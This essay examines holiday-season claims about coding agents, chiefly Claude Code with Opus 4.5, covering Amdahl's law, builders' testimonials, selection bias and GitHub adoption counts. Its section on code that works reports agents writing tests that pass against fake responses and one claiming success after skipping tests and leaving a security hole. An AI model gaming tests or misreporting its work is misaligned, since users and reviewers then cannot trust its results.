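Amdahl's law puts a number on how much the missing work matters. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about the limits of adding more processors to a computer, but it applies to any job in which only one part gets faster. If a share *p* of the job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the speed-up of the whole is:

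1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Google hasn't published how much of its year went to writing code, so these figures are illustrative. If writing code takes 20% of a project of 50 working weeks, and an agent makes that part 100 times faster, those 10 weeks shrink to half a day, but the other 40 weeks remain. The whole project becomes 1/(0.8 + 0.002), or about 1.25, times faster, and it could be no more than 1.25 times faster even if coding took no time.

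If writing code is 80% of the work, the same agent reduces 40 weeks to two days, and 10 weeks of other work remain. The project becomes about 4.8 times faster, and even instant coding could only make it 5 times faster. Two programmers with the same tool can therefore report very different gains and both be right. Someone building a hobby project alone over Christmas, with nobody to consult and no users to protect, is much closer to the 80% case. For a year's project to shrink to an hour, as in the headlines, everything besides the coding would also have to fit into that hour.

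The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, and here Graham has a point. If a prototype takes an afternoon, a team can build all the competing designs and test them instead of arguing from diagrams. Suppose coding is 20% of the project, exploration and agreement 40%, and hardening 40%. Eliminating coding time alone makes the project 1.25 times faster. If quick prototypes also halve the time for exploration and agreement, it becomes about 1.7 times faster. But extra prototypes can also slow the project if they give people more to review and disagree about.

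### From a toy version to a usable system

Commenters on Hacker News compared Dogan's prototype to the familiar story of an intern who rebuilds a team's yearlong project at a hackathon. One cited a rule of thumb that every day spent on a prototype means a month on the finished project. Another thought it wouldn't take long to copy the commands of DynamoDB, Amazon's large-scale database, but that the commands were never the hard part of building it.

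The kettle recall shows why a prototype can look so complete. A toy version could start the agents, issue all 200 refunds and print a report, and it would pass any test in which nothing crashes. It would issue a double refund only if a machine failed in the instant between paying a refund and recording it. With a few thousand jobs a day, that will happen eventually, but it almost certainly won't happen in an hour of testing unless someone who knows about the problem tests for it.

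Google's public work later in 2026 gives some idea of the distance between a prototype and a production system. On 20 May, four and a half months after the prototype, Dogan and Ethan Bao, an engineering director, announced Agent Executor, an open-source system for running agents across many machines. They wrote that long-running agents were still fragile and "incredibly hard to manage reliably" in production. Google called the system an early preview and was in the middle of a major refactor. In *Google's Agent Executor Takes On the Hard Part of Agentic AI*, analyst Mitch Ashley of the Futurum Group pointed out that even when agents run reliably, companies still have to govern what the agents decide and hold them accountable.

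By mid-August, Google was significantly redesigning the project and had temporarily stopped accepting outside pull requests, according to the project's documentation, *Agent Executor (AX)* (2026). The documentation says that teams across Google had built several systems for distributed work over the years, kept solving similar problems, and noticed that certain designs lasted. They then set out to turn those lessons into one common layer. This history fits Dogan's January account of ideas that survived.

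Google hasn't connected Agent Executor to the holiday prototype, so the seven months that followed can't be treated as time spent finishing the one-hour version. Agent Executor has a wider purpose, and the team developed it in public so that users could test the design before it became fixed. Still, its developers knew the subject extremely well and had access to coding agents, and they hadn't reached a stable release by August.

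Dogan's later work included another quick prototype. In an 11 November post listed by Trendshift, she wrote that AX Studio, a tool for starting and inspecting agent tasks, had "started as an afternoon prototype" and that she was thinking of making it official.

### Did the year of thinking come from Google or from Claude?

Dogan wrote that it takes years to learn ideas, test them in products and find patterns that last, but once you have that knowledge, building is no longer very hard. She said it had become "totally trivial" to use it to build the thing again, without the old version's baggage. If she's right, companies should worry less about preserving old code and more about keeping the people who understand why it looks the way it does. Bad early decisions would also be easier to undo, since the team could start over with what it has learned.

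Other programmers reported much the same. Gene Sobolev replied that he had rebuilt one of his systems in a couple of hours, but only because he had already spent three years on it. A new idea had taken him a few months to understand. Willison (2026), in *41 posts tagged "agentic-engineering"*, recommended an essay by Lalit Maganti, who spent eight years thinking about a set of tools for the database SQLite and then three months building them with AI. Maganti's three months are probably a better guide than Sobolev's couple of hours to how long a finished product takes, even when the builder knows exactly what to build.

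The view that the hard part was knowing what to build is harder to defend because Claude Code gave Dogan advice she didn't ask for. If it arrived at the right architecture without instructions, then it supplied some of the knowledge that supposedly takes years to acquire. *The Influentists* (2026), a critical blog post, avoids this problem by asserting that Dogan guided the agent with concepts from months of earlier work. It is right that her post came with no code or method that others could check. But its account goes beyond what Dogan said, which was that she had not prompted in depth about design.

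Her own statements also don't fully agree. In the clarification, she said agents do well "when prompted with the best ideas that survived". In the reply, she said the agent found the ideal pattern without instructions. Perhaps she described the requirements but not the architecture. After a year on the problem, though, she knew which requirements mattered. If agents must survive crashes and never overwrite each other's data, an event log with a single writer is close to the standard solution.

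A Hacker News commenter asked whether she could have written that problem statement a year earlier. Another compared the episode to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A third, by contrast, thought she had supplied only the problem and that Claude had independently reached a solution the team had spent months arguing over. It is a pity that she didn't publish the three paragraphs with the post, since they would do much to settle this and by her account contained nothing proprietary.

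Claude could also have learned the pattern from published systems. Its advice would be just as useful to a user, but it would be weaker evidence that the model replaced a year of Google's thinking. Google's engineers could read the same published work and still needed the year to find out which design worked, while Claude Code only recommended one.

One good recommendation is also weak evidence that the next will be good. If there were five plausible designs and the agent picked at random, it would choose the team's favourite one time in five. Running the same prompt twenty times and counting how often the agent chose that design would have taken little effort. I think that Claude Code probably contributed real design knowledge, but that only someone who had been through the team's year of work could tell it was the right knowledge.

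### Testing agents in a field you know

Dogan advised sceptics to try a coding agent in a domain where they are already expert, and to build something complex from scratch "where you can be the judge of the artifacts". This is good advice because beginners often can't see the worst faults in generated code, such as the payment bug in Karpathy's MenuGen. A newcomer to distributed systems would be happy to see 200 refunds succeed and wouldn't think to ask, as an expert would within minutes, what happens if a machine dies halfway through one.

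Dogan's test is a better way to judge the code than to predict what other people will get. Experts write better prompts, often without noticing how much they have put into them, and an agent starting from scratch doesn't have to deal with the old code that most professionals work with. A sceptic can correct for some of this by writing down the expected design before starting, so that they don't later mistake a plausible answer for the one they had in mind. They can also include a problem from the same field that they haven't solved yet, since they can still judge the answer but can't have put it in the prompt.

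## Malte Ubl and other engineers who built software over the break

Olson reported that Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of the web host Vercel, told the Wall Street Journal he had used Claude Code to finish a complex project in a week that would have taken him about a year without AI. He spent ten hours a day of his vacation building software and said each run gave him an endorphin rush like playing a Las Vegas slot machine.

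### A year's work in a week

If a working year has 48 weeks, the ratio is 48 to 1. But Ubl worked seven ten-hour days, or 70 hours, and 48 ordinary 40-hour weeks come to 1,920 hours, so the ratio in hours is about 27 to 1. It could be higher, because Olson reports the ten-hour days and the project separately, and Ubl may have spent some of that time on other software. If he spent half of it that way, the project took 35 hours and the ratio is about 55 to 1.

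The year is much less certain than the week because Ubl never built the project by hand and could only estimate how long that would take. It also isn't clear whether he meant a year of full-time work or of spare time. Chief technology officers rarely have 40 hours a week for a side project. If he meant spare time at eight hours a week, the handmade version would have taken 384 hours, and the ratio would drop to 5.5 to 1.

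Ubl might also have built something smaller by hand. Karpathy had noticed that people take on more when code takes less effort to write. If Ubl would have settled for half as much, the fair comparison is with half a year of work. But programmers often underestimate how long their projects will take, so the year he estimated could easily have become two.

A former Apple Music executive who writes the blog Fistfulayen makes a similar comparison, arguing that Claude Code and Codex could build better apps in a day than small teams at several of the executive's past companies had built in a couple of years. The executive knew how long the old apps took but hadn't rebuilt them with the new tools, and Ubl hadn't built his software without them. Measuring the difference properly would require building the same software both ways, to the same standard, and hardly anyone will spend a year on the slower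 version just to check.

So Ubl's comments are consistent with a speed-up of about fivefold to more than fiftyfold. Even a fivefold speed-up would be a very large gain for someone who had been a software engineer for 20 years, 11 of them at Google.

### just-bash, the likely project

Olson doesn't name the project. The obvious candidate is just-bash, which Ubl announced on 27 December. Posting on X as cramforce, he called it "my holiday project" and said Opus 4.5 had written essentially all of it. He doesn't mention a week or a year in the post, so the connection is a guess.

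Bash is a language for giving commands to a computer, and coding agents use it constantly. Suppose an agent working for the online shop needs to count the orders that include a kettle. It can write one line of bash that searches the order file for "kettle" and passes the matching lines to a second command, which counts them. To run that line, a program needs a parser to split it into its parts and an interpreter to carry out the first command and feed the result to the second. just-bash does all this inside its own enclosed file system. Ubl says the agent can explore the files it is given but can't write to the real computer or leave its assigned folder.

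This job suits a coding agent unusually well. Ubl pointed out that agents are good at reproducing bash and at writing textbook parsers and interpreters. The original bash also defines the right behavior in almost every case, so Ubl didn't have to work out what the program should do, which took Dogan's team much of its year. Ubl imported compatibility tests from Oils, another shell project, and reported that just-bash passed "a very good chunk" of them.

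Ubl wrote that there was a lot of code, that he hadn't read it all, and that the result was "very much a hack", though a really useful one. He also called it secure, with the note "caveats apply", but his tests support that claim least. Compatibility tests check whether an ordinary script gives the right output, not whether a hostile script can escape from the enclosed file system. Somebody would have to attack the system or read the code closely to find that out.

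If just-bash was the year-long project, Ubl would have known every part of it after writing it by hand. Using Opus over the holiday, he got a working program that he only partly knew, and he would have to learn the rest whenever something broke.

### A few hundred lines, some from a phone

Gergely Orosz, a former Uber engineer, writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a widely read newsletter about the software industry. Over the break he built some features he had put off for months, for group subscriptions and his newsletter's admin panel. In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*, Orosz (2026) explained that he prompted the model, reviewed the output, made sure the old and new tests passed, and then asked for final adjustments. He put a few hundred lines into production this way. He used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and both did better than he had expected.

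Orosz then did some of the work from his phone while travelling. He connected the web version of Claude Code to GitHub, where he keeps his code, and typed requests into the Claude app. Claude made the changes and opened pull requests. Each pull request automatically triggered the tests, including some that Claude couldn't run itself, and Orosz reviewed and merged the changes on his phone. He admitted that the work was low-risk and that automated tests covered all the business logic, such as the rules for who pays what.

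A few hundred lines is only about two of Cherny's average pull requests, so Orosz's experience is little evidence about large projects. But he had read the code, he described the safeguards, and the code went into the part of his business that paying customers use. His account is therefore more useful than Ubl's to someone deciding whether to try the same thing at work.

Orosz also wrote that he now lets Claude Code generate all the code he commits, and that a figure of 90% AI-generated code felt true enough for his own work. He uses popular languages and frameworks, which are common in models' training data. He expected start-ups and greenfield projects to reach that level first. At a conference he hosted later that winter, Orosz met an engineer who programs embedded devices in C and assembly language and still wrote more code by hand than with agents.

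Orosz's January article quoted several engineers who had decided that AI was good enough to write most of their code, including Dogan, Ubl and Thorsten Ball. Ball works on Amp, a rival to Claude Code. The article quoted a passage from his newsletter, *Joy & Curiosity #68* (Ball, 2026), in which he wrote that Amp was now faster and better at writing code than he was, and that typing code by hand frustrated him the way filling in a printed form does.

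Ball, though, had come to this view over the whole of 2025 rather than over Christmas. Later in January, he said he considered Google's Gemini 3, not Opus 4.5, the inflection point. When he saw the other posts next to his own, he wrote that the holiday season "apparently really woke something up". Part of him wanted to find a non-arrogant way to say "I told you".

### Hansson and Wathan

Orosz acknowledged that Dogan, Ball and Ubl all worked for companies selling AI tools to developers. So he added two well-known programmers with no such ties, David Heinemeier Hansson and Adam Wathan.

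Hansson created Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, and is chief technology officer of 37signals, where Manrubia also works. In the summer of 2025 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that he typed all his own code. On 7 January, Hansson (2026) wrote in *Promoting AI agents* that agents were "fully capable of producing production-grade contributions to real-life code bases". He had used them to fix small bugs, finish substantial features and draft major new projects.

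Orosz described Hansson's change of view as a flip, while Ball, who had interviewed Hansson shortly before, thought he had shifted "at least slightly". Ball's wording seems more accurate for January. In the summer, Hansson had complained about autocomplete, comparing it to a partner who keeps stealing the keyboard, and he still disliked it. Agents appealed to him because they do the work separately and return something to review, as members of a team would. In October, Karpathy had preferred autocomplete to agents.

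Hansson also gave Claude Code limited credit in his post. He used Opus 4.5 and several rival models, two of them Chinese, inside OpenCode, a harness that can switch between them. He thought better models explained part of the change, but that more of it came from giving models tools to control the terminal, run tests and look up documentation.

Hansson's main reservation was about how much of his code agents could write. He said he was nowhere close to 90%, at least "if I hold the line on quality and cohesion". Orosz had said the day before that 90% was about right for him. Both can be correct, because Orosz was adding features to a system that mostly had to work, while Hansson also wanted new code to fit the design of everything around it, which tests can't check.

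By April, Hansson had moved to what *DHH's new way of writing code* (2026) calls an agent-first approach. In June, Russell (2026) introduced him in *On Rails* as someone who saw taking AI seriously as a professional obligation. At 37signals, Manrubia also had Claude Opus plan and carry out a large clean-up of Basecamp, the company's 12-year-old project-management product, and then had two other models review the changes.

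Wathan created Tailwind CSS, a tool for styling web pages, and had more reason than most to resent AI. In early January he had to lay off three people he described as among the most talented he had ever worked with. Ball quoted a commenter who blamed AI, since Tailwind's business sold ready-made page components that a model can now generate. Praising these tools would not have helped Wathan sell his own product.

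But his change of mind came too early to be evidence for a threshold in November. He described his move from scepticism to AI coding in a June 2025 podcast episode, *I've changed my mind on AI coding* (2025), five months before Opus 4.5. He said that AI was good at grunt work for experienced developers but struggled when the user lacked expertise. According to Jackson, in *Changed my mind*, he estimated that grunt work makes up 90% of programming. That estimate would justify a lot of enthusiasm even without a new model.

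### What the holiday projects had in common

Less famous programmers also wrote about their holiday projects, often in more detail. The developer behind the blog Thought Eddies built Apple software and a browser game with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and was working on two or three projects at once by the end. Eric J. Ma (2025), a data scientist, set aside 19 to 28 December to see how much he could ship with Opus 4.5 in OpenCode. He worked across six repositories (folders of code for separate projects), and the result surprised him. His experiment was more deliberate than most holiday tinkering, but he had no similar ten-day period without an agent to compare it with.

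| Builder | Work | Main check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ubl | just-bash, a command interpreter for agents | Imported compatibility tests; he read only part of the code |
| Orosz | Subscription features and an admin panel | His own review and automated tests |
| Thought Eddies | Apple software and a browser game | Trying each draft and refining it |
| Fistfulayen | A party RSVP system, a personal planner, a blog redesign | Everyday use |
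| Hansson | Fixes, features and drafts in professional code bases | His own review |

Most of these were side projects with one person in charge, which saves time on decisions. The Thought Eddies developer needed a text editor inside an app, and Claude tried several that didn't feel right. The developer then told it to use Monaco, the editor at the core of Microsoft's VS Code, simply because they liked it. At a company, the same choice might have needed a meeting, a comparison document and approval.

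A person working alone can also change the goal, which is harder when building for a customer under contract. If the agent struggles with one feature but offers a decent alternative, the builder can happily accept it. Thought Eddies reports several pleasant surprises of this kind.

The builders were mostly experts, and their expertise still mattered. Thought Eddies says the first draft is rarely right and warns that anyone without at least a rough idea of what they want "will get lost in the slop". Claude Code got stuck on one set of warnings, undoing and redoing the same two fixes until the developer gave the problem to GPT-5.2. A beginner might not have noticed the loop or known to try another model.

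Fistfulayen is a partial exception, because its author had been an executive, not an engineer by trade. The blog describes taking walks in the woods, typing some prompts afterwards and approving the results over a snack. But it also predicts that product managers who build this way at work will hand the software to engineers for integration, security review, hardening and release, none of which a personal planner needs.

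Mistakes also did little harm. If the RSVP system loses a reply, the host can phone the guest. Retrying was cheap for people on a flat subscription. In early January, Anthropic cracked down on other harnesses that were using Claude Code subscriptions, and Ball noted that many people only then realized that $200 a month wasn't the real price of all those tokens. He thought the plans were heavily subsidized, though he had a competing product to promote.

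Thought Eddies reports success on larger projects too, with code bases of 10,000 and 100,000 lines. A few months earlier, agents had tended to duplicate existing functionality until the project became too tangled for them to continue. Claude Code had become much better at searching for existing code first, although it slowed down as the code base grew.

Ball pointed to Michael Fogus, who helps maintain the programming language Clojure, as an expert whose work has almost none of these advantages. Fogus wrote in his end-of-year review that he'd had "zero success" using language models for that work. He explained that designing a language means facing new problems on behalf of everyone who already depends on it, and that in his case "the bottleneck is absolutely not the code". Ball called Fogus's paragraph very smart and very true, though he is enthusiastic about coding agents and sells one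 himself.

### A skill "one-shotted"

Some of the people Olson interviewed or quoted said they felt awe and then sadness as they realized the program could reproduce expertise they had spent a career building. Andrew Duca, chief executive of the cryptocurrency tax service Awaken Tax, had been coding since middle school. "I spent my whole life developing this skill," he said, and Claude Code had "literally one-shotted" it. To one-shot an opponent in a video game is to kill it with a single blow, and programmers also use the word when a model completes a task from a single prompt.

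The remark is too strong if taken literally, since the other holiday builders had to keep correcting and refining what they got. But Duca acted on it. He had been planning to hire software engineers and decided not to, because he thought Claude Code made him five times more productive. That decision is better evidence that he was sincere than a post on X, although it doesn't show that his estimate was right.

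The estimate could affect hiring even if it applies to only a small part of his time. Suppose a chief executive codes for ten hours a week. A fivefold gain would produce 50 hours' worth of output, and the extra 40 hours equal one full-time engineer. If the company therefore decides not to hire an engineer, but the true gain is only twofold, it will be 30 hours a week short. It will also lack the engineer's other contributions, such as reviewing the chief executive's code or fixing outages overnight.

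Orosz, who had enjoyed merging code from his phone, felt the loss too. In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, he wrote that "something valuable is being taken away, and suddenly". He remembered how daunting his first university class in C had been, how lost he felt in the complex code at his first job, and how many years it took to become good. Some of his best memories of building software were of holding several ideas in his head while typing, then running the program and seeing it work. He wondered whether directing agents on harder problems might one day feel the same.

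On 2 January, Willison (2026) quoted the technologist Ben Werdmuller's prediction that tech workers would split into two camps. People who care about outcomes would be excited to get their work to users sooner, and people who find meaning in the engineering itself would be upset to lose it. Orosz seems to belong to both camps, as Ball did for a while. Ball was sad when writing code stopped being fun, and wondered whether he loved programming. He stopped being sad when he decided that his motivation was learning things and making computers do what had seemed impossible.

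Some weeks later Ball found himself typing code again, perhaps ten or twenty lines. Someone at an Amp event in Singapore asked him why, given that he had just told the audience how well agents now work on their own. His answer, which he recounts in *Joy & Curiosity #76*, was that "to build software means to learn". While building something, he said, you find out what it should do and why your first ideas about it were naive.

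## The case for discounting the holiday accounts

The most serious version of the sceptics' case is that the posts about Claude Code over the break could have been misleading even if everyone who wrote them was honest. On this view, people with a stake in AI tried an exciting new tool on easy projects, those who got good results posted about them, and hardly anyone had yet had to maintain the code.

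### Who was speaking

Several of the enthusiasts had money at stake. Cherny makes Claude Code, and Ubl's employer, Vercel, hosts the websites and apps that people build with such tools. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service called Every, supplied the phrase "infinite vibe coding machine" that Axios put in its headline, and said the tool could give one engineer the productivity of four or five. Orosz acknowledged that some of his own examples came from people at AI companies. Willison is an independent writer, but by September 2026 his blog's sponsor was Greptile, which sells AI code review.

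One commenter on Hacker News also accused Karpathy of "hype creation", and another wrote that a hundred "nano-sized projects" don't add up to maintaining one large code base. A third complained that the forum had celebrated Karpathy in October, when he found agents unhelpful on nanochat, but "now it is working for him he's suddenly not an expert". Someone replied that these were different people with different opinions. The point about large code bases is a good one whatever Karpathy's motives were.

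Dogan praised a competitor's product, which is the usual reply to this objection and a good reason to believe she wasn't advertising Claude Code. But Google also sells models to programmers, so it benefits when people believe in coding agents. Hansson and Wathan are better examples because neither sells a coding agent, though Wathan had changed his mind months before Opus 4.5 came out.

Someone who fears the technology has even less reason to exaggerate how good it is. In *My personal tipping point* (2026), a programmer reported writing most of their code with agents and Opus 4.5 during the working week of 12 to 16 January. They called the tools "a clear productivity boost", but felt "a strong sense of dread" and worried about losing their job. They gave a modest example of spending 30 minutes adding menus to a data-processing tool, using a library they had never used.

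### Which results got posted

A Hacker News commenter observed that blog posts "rarely show the 20 other times it failed to build something". This omission makes the posts a poor basis for judging the tool.

Suppose 100,000 people try a coding agent over the holidays, and 1 in 1,000 gets a spectacular result and posts about it. That produces 100 striking posts, more than most people would read. Readers couldn't tell from those posts whether the other 99,900 people had each saved an hour or wasted a whole weekend.

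The number of posts also depends on how many people try the tool. If only 20,000 had tried it in an ordinary month, the same odds would have produced 20 posts. A reader would then see five times as many success stories at Christmas even if the tool had not improved.

The same thing can happen with one person's projects. If each idea has a 10% chance of turning out impressively, someone who tries 20 ideas has an 88% chance of at least one success to show off. Willison admitted in May, long after the excitement, that he had quietly retired many of his holiday projects.

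Another commenter replied that the failures "basically don't matter", because you can throw them away and lose only a few dollars. This is reasonable if you notice the failure quickly. But an Opus user in the discussion of Karpathy's post described spending about $200 in one day on code that then needed extensive rewriting by hand.

A better reply is to look at people who would have posted whether or not they were impressed. Willison, for example, tests most major models in public, and his release-day note on Opus 4.5 was lukewarm. His willingness to publish a disappointing result makes any favorable result he reports later more believable.

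Selection can still distort accounts of people changing their minds. Willison collects posts about the improvement under the tag "november-2025-inflection", where a post by a sceptic who tried again and remained unimpressed wouldn't obviously belong. If 10,000 sceptics tried the tools again and a lucky run convinced 1% of them, there would be 100 sincere stories of changed minds.

### Easy projects in popular languages

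Most of the holiday projects were small and new, with one person in charge. A Hacker News commenter objected that "mid-level engineers are not tasked with atomic, greenfield projects". The commenter expected Opus 4.5 to do well if asked for a whole app, but when asked for a feature at work, it used strange abstractions and often needed several attempts.

Programmers in some fields reported much worse results. One wrote that Opus 4.5 could produce a Windows utility or a web app from a single prompt, but couldn't implement a simple shadow algorithm from a 2003 paper in C++, a language common in games and graphics. The programmer had also asked it to take the code that divides work among processor cores in a later edition of the game Doom 3 and add it to the original, giving it both code bases, an explanation and an expert's written review. They found the agents "terrible with C++" and not much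 better at Rust. They answered the charge that engineers were "sleeping on" the technology by saying they were waiting for it to become useful.

Experiences with Rust varied widely, though. In *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, a discussion that facoundolano started on the forum Lobsters, one commenter said that almost every model had produced the Rust code they wanted at the first attempt. Another pointed out that the result depends on the prompt, the harness and the existing code, even with the same model. Two Rust programmers can therefore disagree completely without either being wrong.

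Some of the bad reports were also about products other than Claude Code. One person complained that they couldn't get Claude to update one file in their code base correctly, but their employer provided only a Claude Teams subscription and they had no access to Claude Code. Another had used Opus 4.5 through GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and others urged them to try again in Claude Code. This advice may have been right, but enthusiasts can blame the set-up for any failure. The graphics programmer had supplied a good deal of help, and it is hard to see what else a reasonable person would have tried.

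### Code that works today

Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in the New York Times in February 2026 that he had cleaned up a large data set for a friend and made it easy to explore. According to Willison's extract, Ford would once have charged $350,000 for this. But that price covered a product manager, a designer, two engineers and four to six months of design, coding and testing, much of which a friend doesn't need.

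Much of that extra work goes into finding faults that don't show up in a demonstration. One commenter complained that Claude Code wrote tests that passed without testing anything, because it had replaced the real responses with fake ones. In the online shop, that could mean testing refunds against a fake payment company that approves every request. The programmer would see every test pass while real customers got no money.

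*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026) describes an agent that tended to patch problems instead of solving them properly, a related fault that its author found the most annoying of all. When writing a parser, the agent used simple text patterns to decide whether a word was a variable, a theorem or a definition. It recognized that the patterns weren't enough, but added more rules of thumb. Code like this can work for the examples at hand while becoming harder to fix with every patch.

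Eventually the agent may be unable to repair its own work. A Hacker News user gave Opus 4.5 a directory of code containing an error it had introduced in an earlier session. Opus recognized a well-known method for drawing graphs and immediately identified the file with the error, which the user called "unbelievably impressive", but it couldn't fix the error.

The most detailed evidence on this point comes from a developer with more than 15 years' experience who runs a learning site for programmers. In January the developer added about 50,000 lines to a three-year-old code base of about 100,000, and Claude Code generated most of them. One task was a profile page for the site's authors, with a dashboard for editing it. Claude Code produced about 2,000 lines that technically worked, but it did not ensure that each nickname was unique, which was an explicit requirement. It also skipped the relevant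 tests, claimed success, and left a security hole that would let an author publish a link that ran code in a visitor's browser.

The developer listed every fault in one long prompt, and Claude Code fixed almost none of them properly. It did very well after the developer undid the changes and gave it one explicit instruction at a time. The job took two full days, and the developer estimated that it would have taken at least a week by hand.

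Another of the developer's tasks casts doubt on the rule that agents succeed when the goal is clear and the tests are good. The site needed to store encrypted files with Google, and thorough tests already existed. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 gave up after half an hour and said the job was impossible. A second attempt failed, as did OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT said that Google didn't support the required kind of encryption. The next day, the developer asked for a version without encryption, got one that worked, and then asked Claude Code to add the encryption, which it did with a few small changes.

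The work took about a day, and the developer thought it would have taken a week by hand. The developer added that someone who already knew Google's system could have done it with an agent in under an hour. This account supports the sceptics on autonomy, but it also supports the enthusiasts on speed, because if the estimate of the manual work is right, the developer was several times faster even with all the failures and reviewing.

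The better-known enthusiasts mostly accepted that prototypes need more work. Dogan called hers a toy version, and Hansson kept reviewing what the agents wrote. The Axios article with the "infinite vibe coding machine" headline also noted that turning a prototype into a secure application often still takes real programming skills. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that anyone can now build anything than against what Dogan and Hansson reported.

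### Earlier waves of enthusiasm

Programmers had heard similar claims before. By Willison's count, the supposedly "best" model changed five times in November 2025 alone, "depending mostly on vibes". A Hacker News commenter who preferred to wait compared the early adopters to people who had bought the first portable CD players. Another quoted Charles Mackay, who wrote in 1841 that people "think in herds" and recover their senses slowly, one by one.

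But someone else in the discussion of Opus 4.5 used much the same history as Dogan to argue against the sceptics. They listed the objections raised since 2022, each dropped as the models overcame it. The only one left on the list by the end of 2025 was that the models couldn't create a complex code base that would last for years. Sceptics replied that everything on the list was greenfield work, and that self-driving cars had also progressed quickly before getting stuck on the last part.

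Willison's later judgements support the person who made the list. In January he predicted that it would become undeniable during 2026 that language models write good code, and in September he judged that this had happened. In November he wrote that Anthropic's launch claim that Opus 4.5 could do tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 had "held up". However, the September judgement came after a year of much stronger models. A sceptic who said at Christmas that Opus 4.5 wasn't ready to look after a large system could have been right about that model, even if the objection didn't last as long as they expected.

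### Woolf and Ashworth change their minds

Max Woolf, a data scientist in San Francisco, wrote in May 2025 that agents were unpredictable, expensive and overhyped. He was suspicious of Opus 4.5 because companies often release disappointing products just before a holiday, when few people are paying attention. He tested it anyway and published a long account in February 2026, which Willison recommended.

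Woolf started by having Claude write a program to collect information about the videos on a YouTube channel. He had written one himself in 2021, so he could judge Claude's version. It worked the first time and was sturdier than his own, although it printed his secret access key on the screen. He then moved on to harder projects, including a music editor that runs in the terminal. Opus couldn't see what it was drawing there and made many layout mistakes. Woolf, who had spent five years testing software for a living, found the bugs and had Opus fix them.

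His most ambitious project was a Rust version of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. Woolf isn't a Rust expert and couldn't vouch for the style of the code, so he measured its speed and compared its results with those of established software. He also released a smaller library, for finding similar items in a large collection, so that others could test his claims. On a Mac it answered single queries up to five times faster than NumPy, the usual Python tool for such calculations, but NumPy was still faster on Windows and Linux.

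Woolf concluded that Opus 4.5 and its successors were "an order of magnitude better" than models released only months earlier, and complained that nobody could say so without seeming to hype them. His experiment doesn't establish that figure. He started using a detailed file of standing instructions when he started testing Opus 4.5, and he suspected that such files might be the main difference between people who get good results and people who don't. He would have needed to give Sonnet 4.5 the same file and tasks to separate the file's effect from the model's. Much of the work on machine learning also used Opus 4.6 and a newer OpenAI model, neither of which existed at Christmas. Still, he tested the work, published many of his prompts and described the failures, which is far more than most holiday posts did.

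Chris Ashworth runs QLab, which makes software for controlling sound and lighting in theatres. He had checked AI coding tools from time to time for two years and thought they were "garbage" every time. In January 2026 he used Claude Code to build a lighting design app in a few days and was astonished. He said he really hated having to call it a career-changing moment, because in some ways he was among the people who hate the technology. Willison wrote up Ashworth's change of mind on 30 January.

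Ashworth's app had an audience of three people, so it is the kind of project that sceptics say proves little. But he said he could never have justified spending his time on something so polished for so few users. An agent can be valuable for work like that even if it does nothing for a company's main product. Ashworth also thought that the tool made good programmers faster at writing good programs and bad programmers faster at writing bad ones. In Willison's transcript, he compares it to a room full of power tools, where an untrained person might lose some fingers. The idea of shipping code that nobody had read terrified him.

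More testimonials, for or against, would have the same selection problems. Usage data would also count the people who had nothing worth posting about, and could show whether people kept using Claude Code once they were back at work. Studies of ordinary work could give programmers similar tasks with and without an agent, on code bases that already have users, and include the time spent on review and repair. Many of the holiday claims rest on a guess about how long the work would have taken by hand, which these studies would replace with a measurement.

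## How far use spread, and whether the model or the free week drove it

In late December 2025, programmers were publishing about twice as many commits made with Claude Code each week as in late September. By mid-March 2026, the weekly number had grown another sevenfold. These counts show the size of the rise better than the holiday testimonials do, but it is harder to tell from them what caused it, because the new model, the free week, the doubled usage limits and the first viral posts all came within about six weeks.

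### Counting commits by the co-author trailer

Claude Code's co-author trailer makes its commits searchable on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Dividing the number found each week by all public commits that week gives Claude Code's share.

An analysis on the blog aifoc.us counted such commits by week. It found 180,000 in the week of 29 September 2025, or 0.7% of the total. The weekly count reached about 370,000 by late December, passed a million by February, and was 2.6 million, or 4.5% of the total, by mid-March.

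Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. In the autumn, the count doubled in about twelve weeks. At that pace, it would have doubled once more by mid-March, to about 750,000. The actual count was three and a half times that. From late December on, it was doubling in a little over four weeks.

The number of Claude Code commits a researcher finds depends heavily on whether they search commit messages as well as the author field. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to the autumn of 2025. Only 28,154 of them, about one in thirty, listed Claude as the main author.

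Searching commit messages for Claude Code's credit line misses a lot of its use. Some users turn the line off, and many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can delete the credit. Nobody outside a company can search its private code. Commits also range from a corrected typo to a day's work, so seven times as many commits doesn't mean seven times as many users.

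Khosravani and Mockus also found that commits crediting any AI agent rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December to 6.7% in March. They calculated these shares only within the 315,426 projects that had at least one such commit between December and April, so the figures don't cover all open-source work. The December figure includes projects that first tried an agent in March, which lowers it.

Their archive also lags behind GitHub. They found 886,122 Claude Code commits over those five months, fewer than aifoc.us found in a single week of February. Both sources show that use grew fast, but they differ greatly on how much use there was.

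Counting projects instead of commits gives a much larger share. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of any coding agent, including instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted one by 21 February 2026. Younger projects were more likely to have adopted agents, but large, mature projects did so at rates similar to smaller ones. Agents had therefore spread well beyond new projects, although a single trace may only mean that one contributor tried an agent once.

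### The forecast of 20 percent

The most widely repeated figure came from the research firm SemiAnalysis. On 5 February, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) reported that Claude Code was authoring 4% of public commits on GitHub and predicted that it would account for more than 20% of all daily commits by the end of 2026.

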